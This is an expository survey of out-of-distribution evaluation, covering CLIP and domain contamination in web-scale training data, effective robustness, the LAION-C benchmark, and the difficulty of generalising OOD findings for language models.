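A strong linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy is good evidence that a large gain in ID accuracy will bring a gain in OOD accuracy, for models and shifts like those tested. A developer who has fitted the line can use it to predict roughly how accurate a new model of the same kind will be on the shifted data. The prediction becomes less reliable if the new model has different pretraining, and it may fail if the shift changes. On CIFAR-10, for example, the linear relationship broke down when Gaussian noise replaced fog.

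The line does not show that models are free of spurious correlations, or that better models are better for every group. Suppose that images of collapsed lungs without a chest tube make up 3 percent of a test set. A new model is 2 points more accurate on the other 97 percent but 30 points less accurate on these. Its overall accuracy still rises by about one point, so it could lie exactly on a rising line while missing far more untreated patients.

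## CLIP and web-scale training: when the test domain is in the training data

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, an image classifier that was much more accurate on several shifted ImageNet test sets than the usual trend would predict from its ImageNet accuracy. It lost much less accuracy on sketches, cartoons and oddly placed objects than models trained on ImageNet did. But CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the web, where sketches and cartoons are common, so it was unclear whether these tests were out-of-distribution for it.

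### How CLIP works and what OpenAI claimed

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, the training task is to pick, from 32,768 pieces of text, the one that accompanied a given image. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its own text get similar vectors.

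To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short description $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a dog". If $f$ is the image network and $g$ the text network, CLIP gives the image $x$ the label

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_c\,\cos\bigl(f(x),\,g(t_c)\bigr),$$

which is the class whose description has the vector closest in direction to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the dataset in question.

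*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, compares its best version with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions and settings) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
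| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of the ImageNet classes) | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The comparison on ImageNet-A is unfair to the ResNet-101, since the images were selected because a very similar network misclassified them. The differences on the other datasets are still large. OpenAI reported that zero-shot CLIP reduces the "robustness gap" by up to 75 percent. This gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on seven shifted datasets.

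OpenAI suggested that ordinary models learn whatever raises their score on the benchmark they train for, even if it doesn't help on other data. To test this, it fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on the seven other datasets did not improve.

That result fits the cheating explanation, but it also shows a problem with the measure. Fitting the classifier widened the gap by almost 10 points without making CLIP much worse at anything. ImageNet accuracy is ID accuracy for the fitted classifier, but not for zero-shot CLIP, which had not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. The zero-shot gap therefore compares CLIP's scores on several outside datasets, including ImageNet, and is not an accuracy drop in the usual sense.

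### Duplicates and domains

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch count as out-of-distribution because they look different from ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. Their designers did not choose them to look different from images on the web. The 2021 paper links CLIP's high score on ImageNet-R to "creative content" in the model's training data.

The same paper reports that zero-shot CLIP labelled 88 percent of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, while people manage 99.75 percent. A search of CLIP's training data found almost no images resembling the digits. The paper says CLIP's approach relies on the hope that such a large and varied training set will make all data effectively in-distribution, and calls this a "naive assumption".

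A test can overlap with training data in two ways. In sample contamination, the training data contain a test image or a near-copy of it. In domain contamination, they contain other images from a domain that is meant to be unseen. If a model has trained on thousands of pencil drawings, none of them from the test set, then a test on pencil drawings has domain contamination but no sample contamination.

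OpenAI's researchers checked for the first kind by searching for near-duplicates of images from 35 test datasets, and found a median overlap of 2.2 percent. The largest gain in accuracy that they could attribute to duplicates was 0.6 points, on a dataset of birds. A calculation for ImageNet-Sketch shows that an effect this small is plausible. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with text, and found near-duplicates for 3.1 percent of the sketches. A CLIP model trained on LAION was right on up to 69 percent of duplicated sketches and on 35 percent of those with no similar counterpart. Even if duplication caused that entire difference, it would add only about one point to the overall score ($0.031\times 34$).

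### Removing the most similar images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspected that close matches short of duplicates might matter more. They measured the similarity $s$ of two images by the cosine between their vectors in a CLIP model. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set, then deleted every LAION image $x$ that was more similar still:

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z).$$

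The starting dataset was a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images, plus the ImageNet training images. The web data was pruned so that it contained nothing closer to the test images than ImageNet did. CLIP was then trained from scratch on the pruned data.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | None | 50.2% | 72.9% |
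| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned for six test sets at once | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing 4 percent of the images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points, which is not negligible. But the pruned model still scored 30 points higher than the roughly 14 percent expected from the usual trend for ImageNet-trained models with its ImageNet accuracy (68.3 percent). They concluded that CLIP's performance owes more to the scale and diversity of its data than to close matches with the test images.

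The experiment removed drawings that resembled the test drawings and kept the rest. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, similar dog sketches were removed from the training data, but sketches of other animals stayed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues said they had not measured true OOD performance. That would require a classifier able to find every sketch in LAION, and they did not see how to decide what counts as a sketch, such as whether to include tattoos or small drawings on objects in a photograph.

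### Removing the domain

A year later, several of the same researchers built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They sorted images by texture. A "natural" image keeps fine-grained texture, as photographs do, and a "rendition" has flat or simplified texture, as most drawings and paintings do. They put mixed and doubtful cases, including many tattoos, in an "ambiguous" class.

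They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers, keeping the rest for validation and testing. For each of the two main classes, natural images and renditions, they set a strict threshold so that 98 percent of the validation images assigned to the class belonged to it. With these thresholds, the classifiers picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from the 200 million LAION images. The natural images became a dataset called LAION-Natural, and the remaining 64 percent of the LAION images went into neither set.

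At least 7.9 percent of LAION's images are therefore renditions, compared with at least 0.4 percent of ImageNet's. In the 2023 data that Mayilvahanan and colleagues had pruned for six test sets, at least 6.4 percent of the images, or about 12 million, were still renditions. So the pruning had left most of the renditions in place.

The team then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of the same size. One was a random sample of LAION, and in two others, renditions replaced 13 million and 16 million of the natural images. They also cleaned the test sets with the same classifiers, because even ImageNet-R contains some natural images. The table shows average accuracy on five natural and seven rendition test sets after cleaning.

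| Training data (57 million images) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest natural | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions, the rest natural | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP classifies fewer than half as many renditions correctly when its training data contains none. Training on LAION-Natural gives the highest accuracy on natural images, so the drop is not due to a generally worse model. On the original, uncleaned test sets, the contrast is slightly smaller, with 22.0 percent accuracy without renditions in training and 40.7 percent with them.

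LAION-Natural lacks both the renditions and the ambiguous images found in the random sample, and some of those ambiguous images contain drawings. The two mixtures in the last two rows also lack ambiguous images, yet they perform at least as well on renditions as the random sample does. Renditions are therefore enough to restore the lost accuracy.

The accuracy drop in these results can also be split into difficulty and transfer gaps, as was done for WILDS. The LAION-Natural model's accuracy falls by 21.9 points from the natural to the rendition tests. A model trained on the random sample, which includes both domains, scores 39.6 percent on renditions, so the transfer gap is 21.8 points and the difficulty gap is about zero. The split is rough because the natural and rendition tests have different classes, but it suggests that renditions are not much harder than photographs for a model trained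 on enough of them.

The two studies are compatible. CLIP needs drawings in its training data, but they don't have to be very close to the test drawings. It may combine what it learns from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog, a possibility that the 2023 study left open.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues go further, writing in their 2024 abstract that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". That is too strong in two respects. First, some ability does transfer: the natural-only model's 17.8 percent is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes, and they also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Second, CLIP's accuracy on drawings is real for someone who wants to sort drawings, however it came about, and is misleading only as evidence about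 domains that are absent from the web.

The classifiers are also imperfect. If they misclassified 2 percent of LAION-Natural, that would be more than a million images, and some might be renditions. The natural-only score would then be slightly too high, and the effect of domain contamination would be underestimated. The effect could also be overestimated, because the team did not control which objects appear in each set. LAION-Natural may therefore have too few examples of objects that people draw more often than they photograph.

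The largest training sets in this experiment had 57 million images, a seventh of what OpenAI used. But at every size from 4 million images upwards, the natural-only models were about 40 percent as accurate as the comparison models on most rendition tests. Because that ratio stayed constant, seven times as many photographs would be unlikely to close the gap.

Renditions do not explain all of CLIP's advantage. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural had about as much effective robustness as those trained on unfiltered LAION data. Understanding that part of the advantage requires looking at how researchers calculate effective robustness for models not trained on ImageNet.

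### Effective robustness with several ID test sets

Calculating effective robustness requires an ID test set, and for ImageNet variants researchers normally use ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this choice can reverse which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million images with text, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models did when the ID test set was drawn from YFCC.

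In an invented example, a model trained on ImageNet scores 70 percent on ImageNet and 40 percent on YFCC, while a model trained on YFCC scores 40 percent on ImageNet and 70 percent on YFCC. Both score 50 percent on the shifted set. A weaker ImageNet-trained model scores 40 percent on ImageNet, 15 percent on YFCC and 24 percent on the shifted set. This weaker model and the YFCC model have the same ImageNet accuracy, so a comparison based only on ImageNet credits the YFCC model with 26 points of extra robustness. A comparison based only on YFCC can exaggerate the robustness of an ImageNet-trained model in the same way. Each model looks robust when its "ID" accuracy is measured on data it did not train on.

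Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies at once, $x$ on the first test set and $y$ on the second:

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\bigl(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\bigr).$$

Here expit is the inverse of the logit function, and $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ come from a regression over many models. The prediction is a plane on logit axes instead of a line. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy under shift minus the accuracy the plane predicts, in percentage points. In the invented example, a plane with $w_x=w_y=0.45$ and $b=-0.2$ predicts 50, 50 and 24 percent for the three models, so none has any effective robustness.

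They fitted such planes to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION images, or on mixtures of the two. LAION has no class labels, so they made a test set by matching its captions to ImageNet class names. The table gives the average effective robustness of the LAION models, in percentage points, and the $R^2$ of the fit to all 107 models.

| Shifted test set | Robustness, ImageNet only | Robustness, both ID sets | $R^2$, ImageNet only | $R^2$, both ID sets |
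|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 | 0.849 | 0.906 |
| Average | +6.0 | 0.0 | | |

When the regression uses accuracy on both ID test sets, the LAION models' average advantage disappears. This is partly a result of the method. A model that does much better on LAION than its ImageNet accuracy suggests has almost certainly trained on LAION, so the two accuracies together indicate which group a model belongs to. The regression can then fit most of the average difference between the groups, whatever its cause.

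Models that were not used to fit the plane provide a better test of it. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, includes models trained on much more of LAION. Their average effective robustness was 22.6 points with ImageNet as the only ID test set and 1.3 points with both ID test sets, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. The plane therefore predicts the accuracy of these larger models quite well.

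LAION models are much better at sketches than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. An effective robustness of zero means that this advantage is about what one would expect from their accuracy on both kinds of training data. Domain contamination probably explains part of this result for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. If at least 7.9 percent of LAION consists of renditions, a test set drawn from LAION is likely to contain some too, and accuracy on it will partly measure skill with renditions. This weakens Shi and colleagues' assumption that ImageNet and LAION are closer to each other than to the shifted test sets.

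The method also requires knowing what every model was trained on. It can't be applied directly to OpenAI's original CLIP, because OpenAI did not publish the 400 million training images, and most large language models present the same problem. Even with public data, each additional training set requires another ID test set and many more models to fit the prediction.

### Building a shift that the web does not contain

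A different response is to make new test images that are unlike anything in the training data. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C for this purpose, as an alternative to ImageNet-C. It has six distortions, each at five strengths:

- **Mosaic** rebuilds the image from small photographs of matching colour.
- **Glitched** moves parts of the image sideways and separates the colours.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes.
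- **Geometric Shapes** covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** changes the brightness of squares in a grid, so that neighbours contrast sharply.

The underlying photographs come from the ImageNet validation set. Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test as the models. Each broad class has 273 photographs, and distorting them in different ways produces about 131,000 images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, as well as 19 people in a darkened laboratory.

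The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. First, a search of LAION easily found images like those in ImageNet-C. Second, the models did much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, where many scores had levelled off. Third, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of two sets of images in a network's feature space, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

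### Whether difficulty is evidence of unfamiliarity

The second argument looks circular, like any definition of OOD data by low accuracy. A test can also be hard for reasons unrelated to training data, such as a distortion that hides the object. At the highest strength, Stickers covers about 92 percent of the object and Geometric Shapes about 93 percent. Li and colleagues also set the strengths so that either people or a standard vision model would be guessing at the highest level. Because they built in much of the difficulty, we can infer little about LAION from it.

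Another of their experiments answers part of this objection. To check that the images still contained enough information, they took a large CLIP-based model and trained it further on ImageNet photographs with the six distortions. This works like a mixed-to-test comparison, with the accuracy that returns after training counting as the transfer gap. The model scored 99.8 percent on undistorted photographs before the extra training, which gives the following split:

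| Distortion | Before training on it | After | Total drop | Difficulty gap | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 54.6 | 19.2 | 35.4 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 48.6 | 6.2 | 42.4 |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 30.0 | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 11.6 | 2.0 | 9.6 |

The table omits Stickers and Geometric Shapes because the published figures conflict. For Geometric Shapes, the summary gives 64.4 percent before training, but the results by strength average about 12 percent.

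The model regained nearly all of its lost accuracy on Vertical Lines and Glitched, so it had failed because it was unprepared for those distortions. On Mosaic, more than a third of the loss remained. The circularity objection is right about the argument from raw difficulty, but the regained accuracy is better evidence that the models lacked suitable training for these distortions.

Even a transfer gap doesn't fully establish how unfamiliar a distortion is, because the gap depends on the model as well as the data. The gap for Luminance Checkerboard is only 9.6 points, perhaps because the web contains many images with patchy lighting, or perhaps because the model handled an unfamiliar distortion well. Li and colleagues say that when a model solves a test almost perfectly, either it generalises very well or the test is not strictly OOD. Easy tests can't all be counted as in-distribution, because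 then no model could be shown to be robust.

The FID does not depend on classification accuracy, so it avoids the circularity, but it compares only whole collections. A test set of only pencil sketches could be far from LAION on average even though LAION contains millions of renditions, so a high FID does not rule out domain contamination. Searching LAION for the nearest neighbours of each LAION-C image, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for ImageNet-Sketch, would be a more direct check, particularly since photographic mosaics and "glitch art" exist online.

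### Models and people on LAION-C

Each participant saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The practice rounds used other distortions, so participants could not prepare for the real ones. The table gives average accuracy over the five distortion strengths for the human participants, GPT-4o (a multimodal model from OpenAI), and two of the best vision models, EVA-G and EVA02-L. Both are large image networks that learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images.

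| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
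| **All six** | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead. The averages support this, but the lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. EVA-G scores below the best person on all of the first three, and EVA02-L is roughly level. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averages 19.9 percent over all six, so models have improved greatly since that generation, whether or not they now beat people.

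The human figures are also less precise than the models'. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so "best person" means the best of about six people. With 300 images per distortion, a single person's score has a 95 percent margin of error of more than 5 points. This makes the comparison uncertain on Vertical Lines and Glitched, but not on Geometric Shapes, where EVA-G leads by 40 points.

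The models may outperform people on covered images because they use different information. When stickers hide nearly the whole object, some models still choose the right class, probably from bits of background that remain visible. Inferring a boat from a strip of water, for example, is a legitimate way to score well, but it could fail for a boat on a trailer. Li and colleagues also found that models and people tended to make mistakes on different images. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images, agreement never rose far above 0.4.

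Covered images may also be somewhat familiar to the EVA models, which were trained to fill in hidden parts of images. A distortion can be absent from every image in a dataset and still resemble something the training method does to those images. Li and colleagues mention this training as a possible reason for the EVA models' success, but the explanation is incomplete because BEiT v2, which was also trained on partly hidden images, scored 43.8 percent on Stickers and only 11.8 percent on Geometric Shapes.

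GPT-4o scored about as well overall as the best people, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 50.2 percent. Both models date from 2024 and have since been replaced, so their scores may not reflect how well current multimodal models would do. A newer model's score would also need a new check for contamination. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C, but they have published the images and described how to make each distortion, so copies could accidentally end up in the next large collection of web images.

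## Language models: one shifted test set does not stand for another

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* that a language model's success on one shifted test set was a poor guide to its success on another. Researchers who test models under distribution shift often use only one shifted test set for each task, and they tend to treat a good score as a sign that the model has learned the task and will cope with other shifts.

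### Seven shifted tests of one task

Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is playing an instrument" follows from "A man is playing a guitar on stage", but "The stage is empty" does not. They left out pairs where the first sentence neither supports nor rules out the second, so every question has two possible answers and guessing scores 50 percent.

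The researchers fine-tuned two families of openly available language models, OPT and OLMo2, in sizes from 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI, whose sentences are based on image captions, or MNLI, which covers ten genres of speech and writing. The other dataset and six more served as shifted test sets. The table gives the accuracy (in percent) of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

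| Test set | Kind of sentence pair | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | Image captions | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | Ten genres | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | General text | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | Shared words that mislead | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | Written to fool earlier models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
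| PAWS | Same words, different order | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT's accuracy drops by 10 points on MNLI and by 46 points on PAWS, where it does no better than guessing. A researcher who tested only on MNLI would have concluded that OPT and OLMo2 are about equally robust, but OPT is ahead by 16 points on SciTail and OLMo2 is ahead by 20 points on PAWS.

The seven tests also differ in purpose. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes three lines of research that all test language models on "OOD" data: adversarial examples, text from new domains, and data that break a known bias in the training set. SciTail contains text from a new domain. HANS and PAWS target a bias, the tendency to answer "yes" whenever two sentences share most of their words. A model with this bias would wrongly accept that "The actor paid the doctor" follows from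 "The doctor paid the actor".

### Partial correlation

Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether scores on different shifted tests rise and fall together as a model trains. A plain correlation would be misleading because training usually raises ID accuracy, which tends to raise the other scores too, as it does for models that show accuracy on the line. They therefore removed the effect of ID accuracy before correlating the scores.

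At each checkpoint $t$ (a saved copy of the model during training), they measured the ID accuracy $s_t^{\text{ID}}$ and the accuracy $s_t^{d}$ on each shifted test $d$. They fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the second from the first, and kept the prediction error:

$$e_t^{d}=s_t^{d}-f^{d}\bigl(s_t^{\text{ID}}\bigr).$$

The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation of these errors over all checkpoints:

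$$\rho^{d_1,d_2}=\operatorname{corr}\bigl(e^{d_1},e^{d_2}\bigr).$$

Suppose the curves predict that a checkpoint with 90 percent ID accuracy will score 75 percent on RTE and 60 percent on HANS, but it scores 78 and 57. The prediction errors are +3 and −3 points. If checkpoints that score above the prediction on RTE generally score below it on HANS, the partial correlation is negative, even if both scores rise during training. Each error resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from other checkpoints of the same model rather than from other models.

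The partial correlations between tests followed no stable pattern. The same pair of tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not get stronger in larger models, and they were not much different after training on MNLI instead of SNLI.

Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. With 128 training examples, every OPT model stayed within 4 points of guessing on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. When models have learned nothing useful for a test, their scores vary mostly by chance and so would correlate little with their scores on another test. The accuracies in the table are therefore stronger evidence that one test cannot replace another than the correlations are.

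Boglioni and colleagues point out that they studied only one task and no models much larger than 30 billion parameters. They also don't know whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. Their checks were mostly inconclusive but suggested that the models had not simply memorised the answers.

### Shortcuts shared by training and test data

Researchers often use shifted tests to catch models that rely on shortcuts, also called spurious correlations. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined how well such tests do this in question answering, where a model must find the answer to a question in a given passage. They ranked ten models, all trained on the SQuAD dataset, in two ways.

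The first ranking used accuracy on five other question-answering datasets. The second used reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing words close to words from the question, or choosing the first name in the passage when the question begins with "who". Each shortcut divides SQuAD's validation questions into those it can solve and those it can't. A model's reliance on a shortcut is the percentage by which its accuracy falls from the first group to the second.

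They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. If two rankings put $C$ pairs of models in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Ten models make 45 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.70 means that the rankings agree on about 38 pairs. At 0.09 they agree on about 25, hardly more than chance. The last column of the table comes from a further experiment, in which the model RoBERTa-Large was trained on each dataset and its average reliance on the same shortcuts was measured.

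| Dataset | $\tau$ between accuracy ranking and shortcut ranking | Shortcut reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Two of the five shifted tests were much worse than the ID test at identifying the models that rely least on shortcuts. T5-Large ranks first on NaturalQuestions, but its accuracy falls by an average of 4.7 percent when a shortcut doesn't work, compared with 3.6 percent for ELECTRA-Large, which ties for the highest accuracy on SQuAD.

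The three better tests have only a small advantage over the ID test, because the difference between 0.81 and 0.70 reflects the order of just two or three pairs of models. The comparison also favours the ID test, because Štefánik and colleagues measured both ID accuracy and shortcut reliance on SQuAD questions. For all ten models, the shortcut with the largest effect was relying on the answer having a certain length, which lowered accuracy by 10 to 17 percent when it failed. No test ranked the models well on this shortcut (the highest $\tau$ was 0.29).

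A shifted test can miss a shortcut because the shortcut also works on the shifted data. Training on TriviaQA or SearchQA made RoBERTa-Large about five times as reliant on the shortcuts as training on SQuAD did, so the shortcuts apparently work on those datasets too. But this can't fully explain why some shifted tests miss shortcuts, because TriviaQA was also the best test for ranking models by shortcut reliance. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions rank models badly because their passages have unusual formatting, so the scores partly reflect how well a model handles the format. They also caution that they could test only for known shortcuts.

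### "OOD" as distance

In research on models that solve reasoning problems, "OOD" has acquired further meanings. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. They used "OOD" for problems far in meaning from the training problems.

They converted 44,785 problems into vectors with a network that gives similar texts similar vectors, and sorted the vectors into three clusters. They used the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster for training. They divided the rest into five equal groups by distance from the centre of the training problems and drew 80 test problems from each group. The table shows how many percentage points two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 gained or lost from training.

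| Model | Nearest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

These figures measure relative robustness, not accuracy drops, because each compares a model with the same model before the extra training, on the same problems. There is no ID accuracy, although the nearest fifth comes close to an ID test.

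Chen and colleagues conclude that the training was harmful on problems far from the training data. The steady decline in both models is reasonable evidence that the benefit shrinks with distance, but the evidence of harm is weak. With 80 problems, a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. Even if the training changed the outcome on only one problem in ten, the 95 percent margin of error on each figure would be about 7 points. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a different way of converting problems into vectors could change which ones count as far away.

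Chen and colleagues also tested problems that changed the rules of mathematics. One problem required adding and subtracting before multiplying and dividing, but the model used the normal order. The larger model scored 41.2 percent on a set of such problems, compared with 74.8 percent on ordinary ones. This change is closer to concept shift than to distance, since the same expression now has a different correct value. Chen and colleagues give no figures on these problems for the models before reinforcement learning, so the weakness may already have been there.

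### "OOD" as difficulty

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, call problems out-of-distribution if they are harder than any in the training set. They tested whether models learn to reason better when trained on easy problems before hard ones, and found no consistent benefit. They used generated problems to avoid any that the models might have seen in pretraining. In one set of arithmetic word problems, the difficulty level is the number of reasoning steps. They trained models on levels 1 to 5 and tested them on levels 1 to 18.

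Here the ID baseline is clearly the accuracy on new problems from the levels used in training. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning with the problems in random order. The ID figures are simple averages over the five levels.

| Model | ID, levels 1–5 | OOD, levels 11–18 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, before | 64% | 3% | 61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, after | 96% | 27% | 69 |
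| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 83% | 44% | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after | 99% | 87% | 12 |

Training made the smaller model more accurate at both ranges of difficulty, but its accuracy drop under shift grew by 8 points. The larger model's drop shrank by 27 points, partly because its in-distribution accuracy had little room to rise.

Mordig and colleagues report that ID accuracy was higher than OOD accuracy in every setting and interpret this as a sign that the models struggle to learn the underlying rules. But problems with more steps offer more chances for a mistake, so accuracy would probably drop somewhat even for a model trained on them. Separating the drop due to difficulty from the drop due to poor transfer would require a model trained on levels 11 to 18.

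Difficulty can also mean different things. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated it from the answers of thousands of language models, with a formula from educational testing. If model $j$ has ability $\theta_j$ and question $i$ has difficulty $\beta_i$, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}.$$

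The resulting difficulties correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. A test set that is OOD in the number of steps may therefore not be OOD in difficulty for models.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups and helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. Sometimes the trained model did worse than the original. They left out results for the group used in training, because testing on it would have reused the training questions. Their baseline is therefore also the original model, not an ID accuracy.

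### What counts as in-distribution after pretraining

Nobody outside the developer can measure ID accuracy for most large language models, because the developer has not published the pretraining data. A test that looks unfamiliar may resemble millions of pretraining documents, much as ImageNet-Sketch resembles drawings in CLIP's training data. Zhao warns that such a model can look robust and still fail when users change their goals or how they interact with it.

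OLMo2's training data are public, but Boglioni and colleagues found it harder than they expected to search such a large collection for their test sets.

Even researchers with perfect access to a language model's training data would have to choose among several training distributions. Developers usually pretrain a model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and then train it further on feedback. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an input as OOD for a particular stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. A coding request in an odd format could be in-distribution for pretraining, which included plenty of code, but OOD for fine-tuning. If the model fails on that request, the format is a more likely cause than a lack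 of knowledge about code.

Wang and colleagues use this definition to argue that adjusting the model can't solve every OOD problem. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some inputs need information that is in neither the model nor the new inputs, such as an event after pretraining. Others need exact calculation that a network cannot reliably perform. No practical change to the model's parameters will handle these inputs, a limit they call the "parameter coverage ceiling".
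2. A system that can search documents, run a calculator or ask a person can handle some of these inputs.
3. Such a system also needs to recognise what kind of shift it faces, choose a response and check the result. They call a system that does all of this "agentic".

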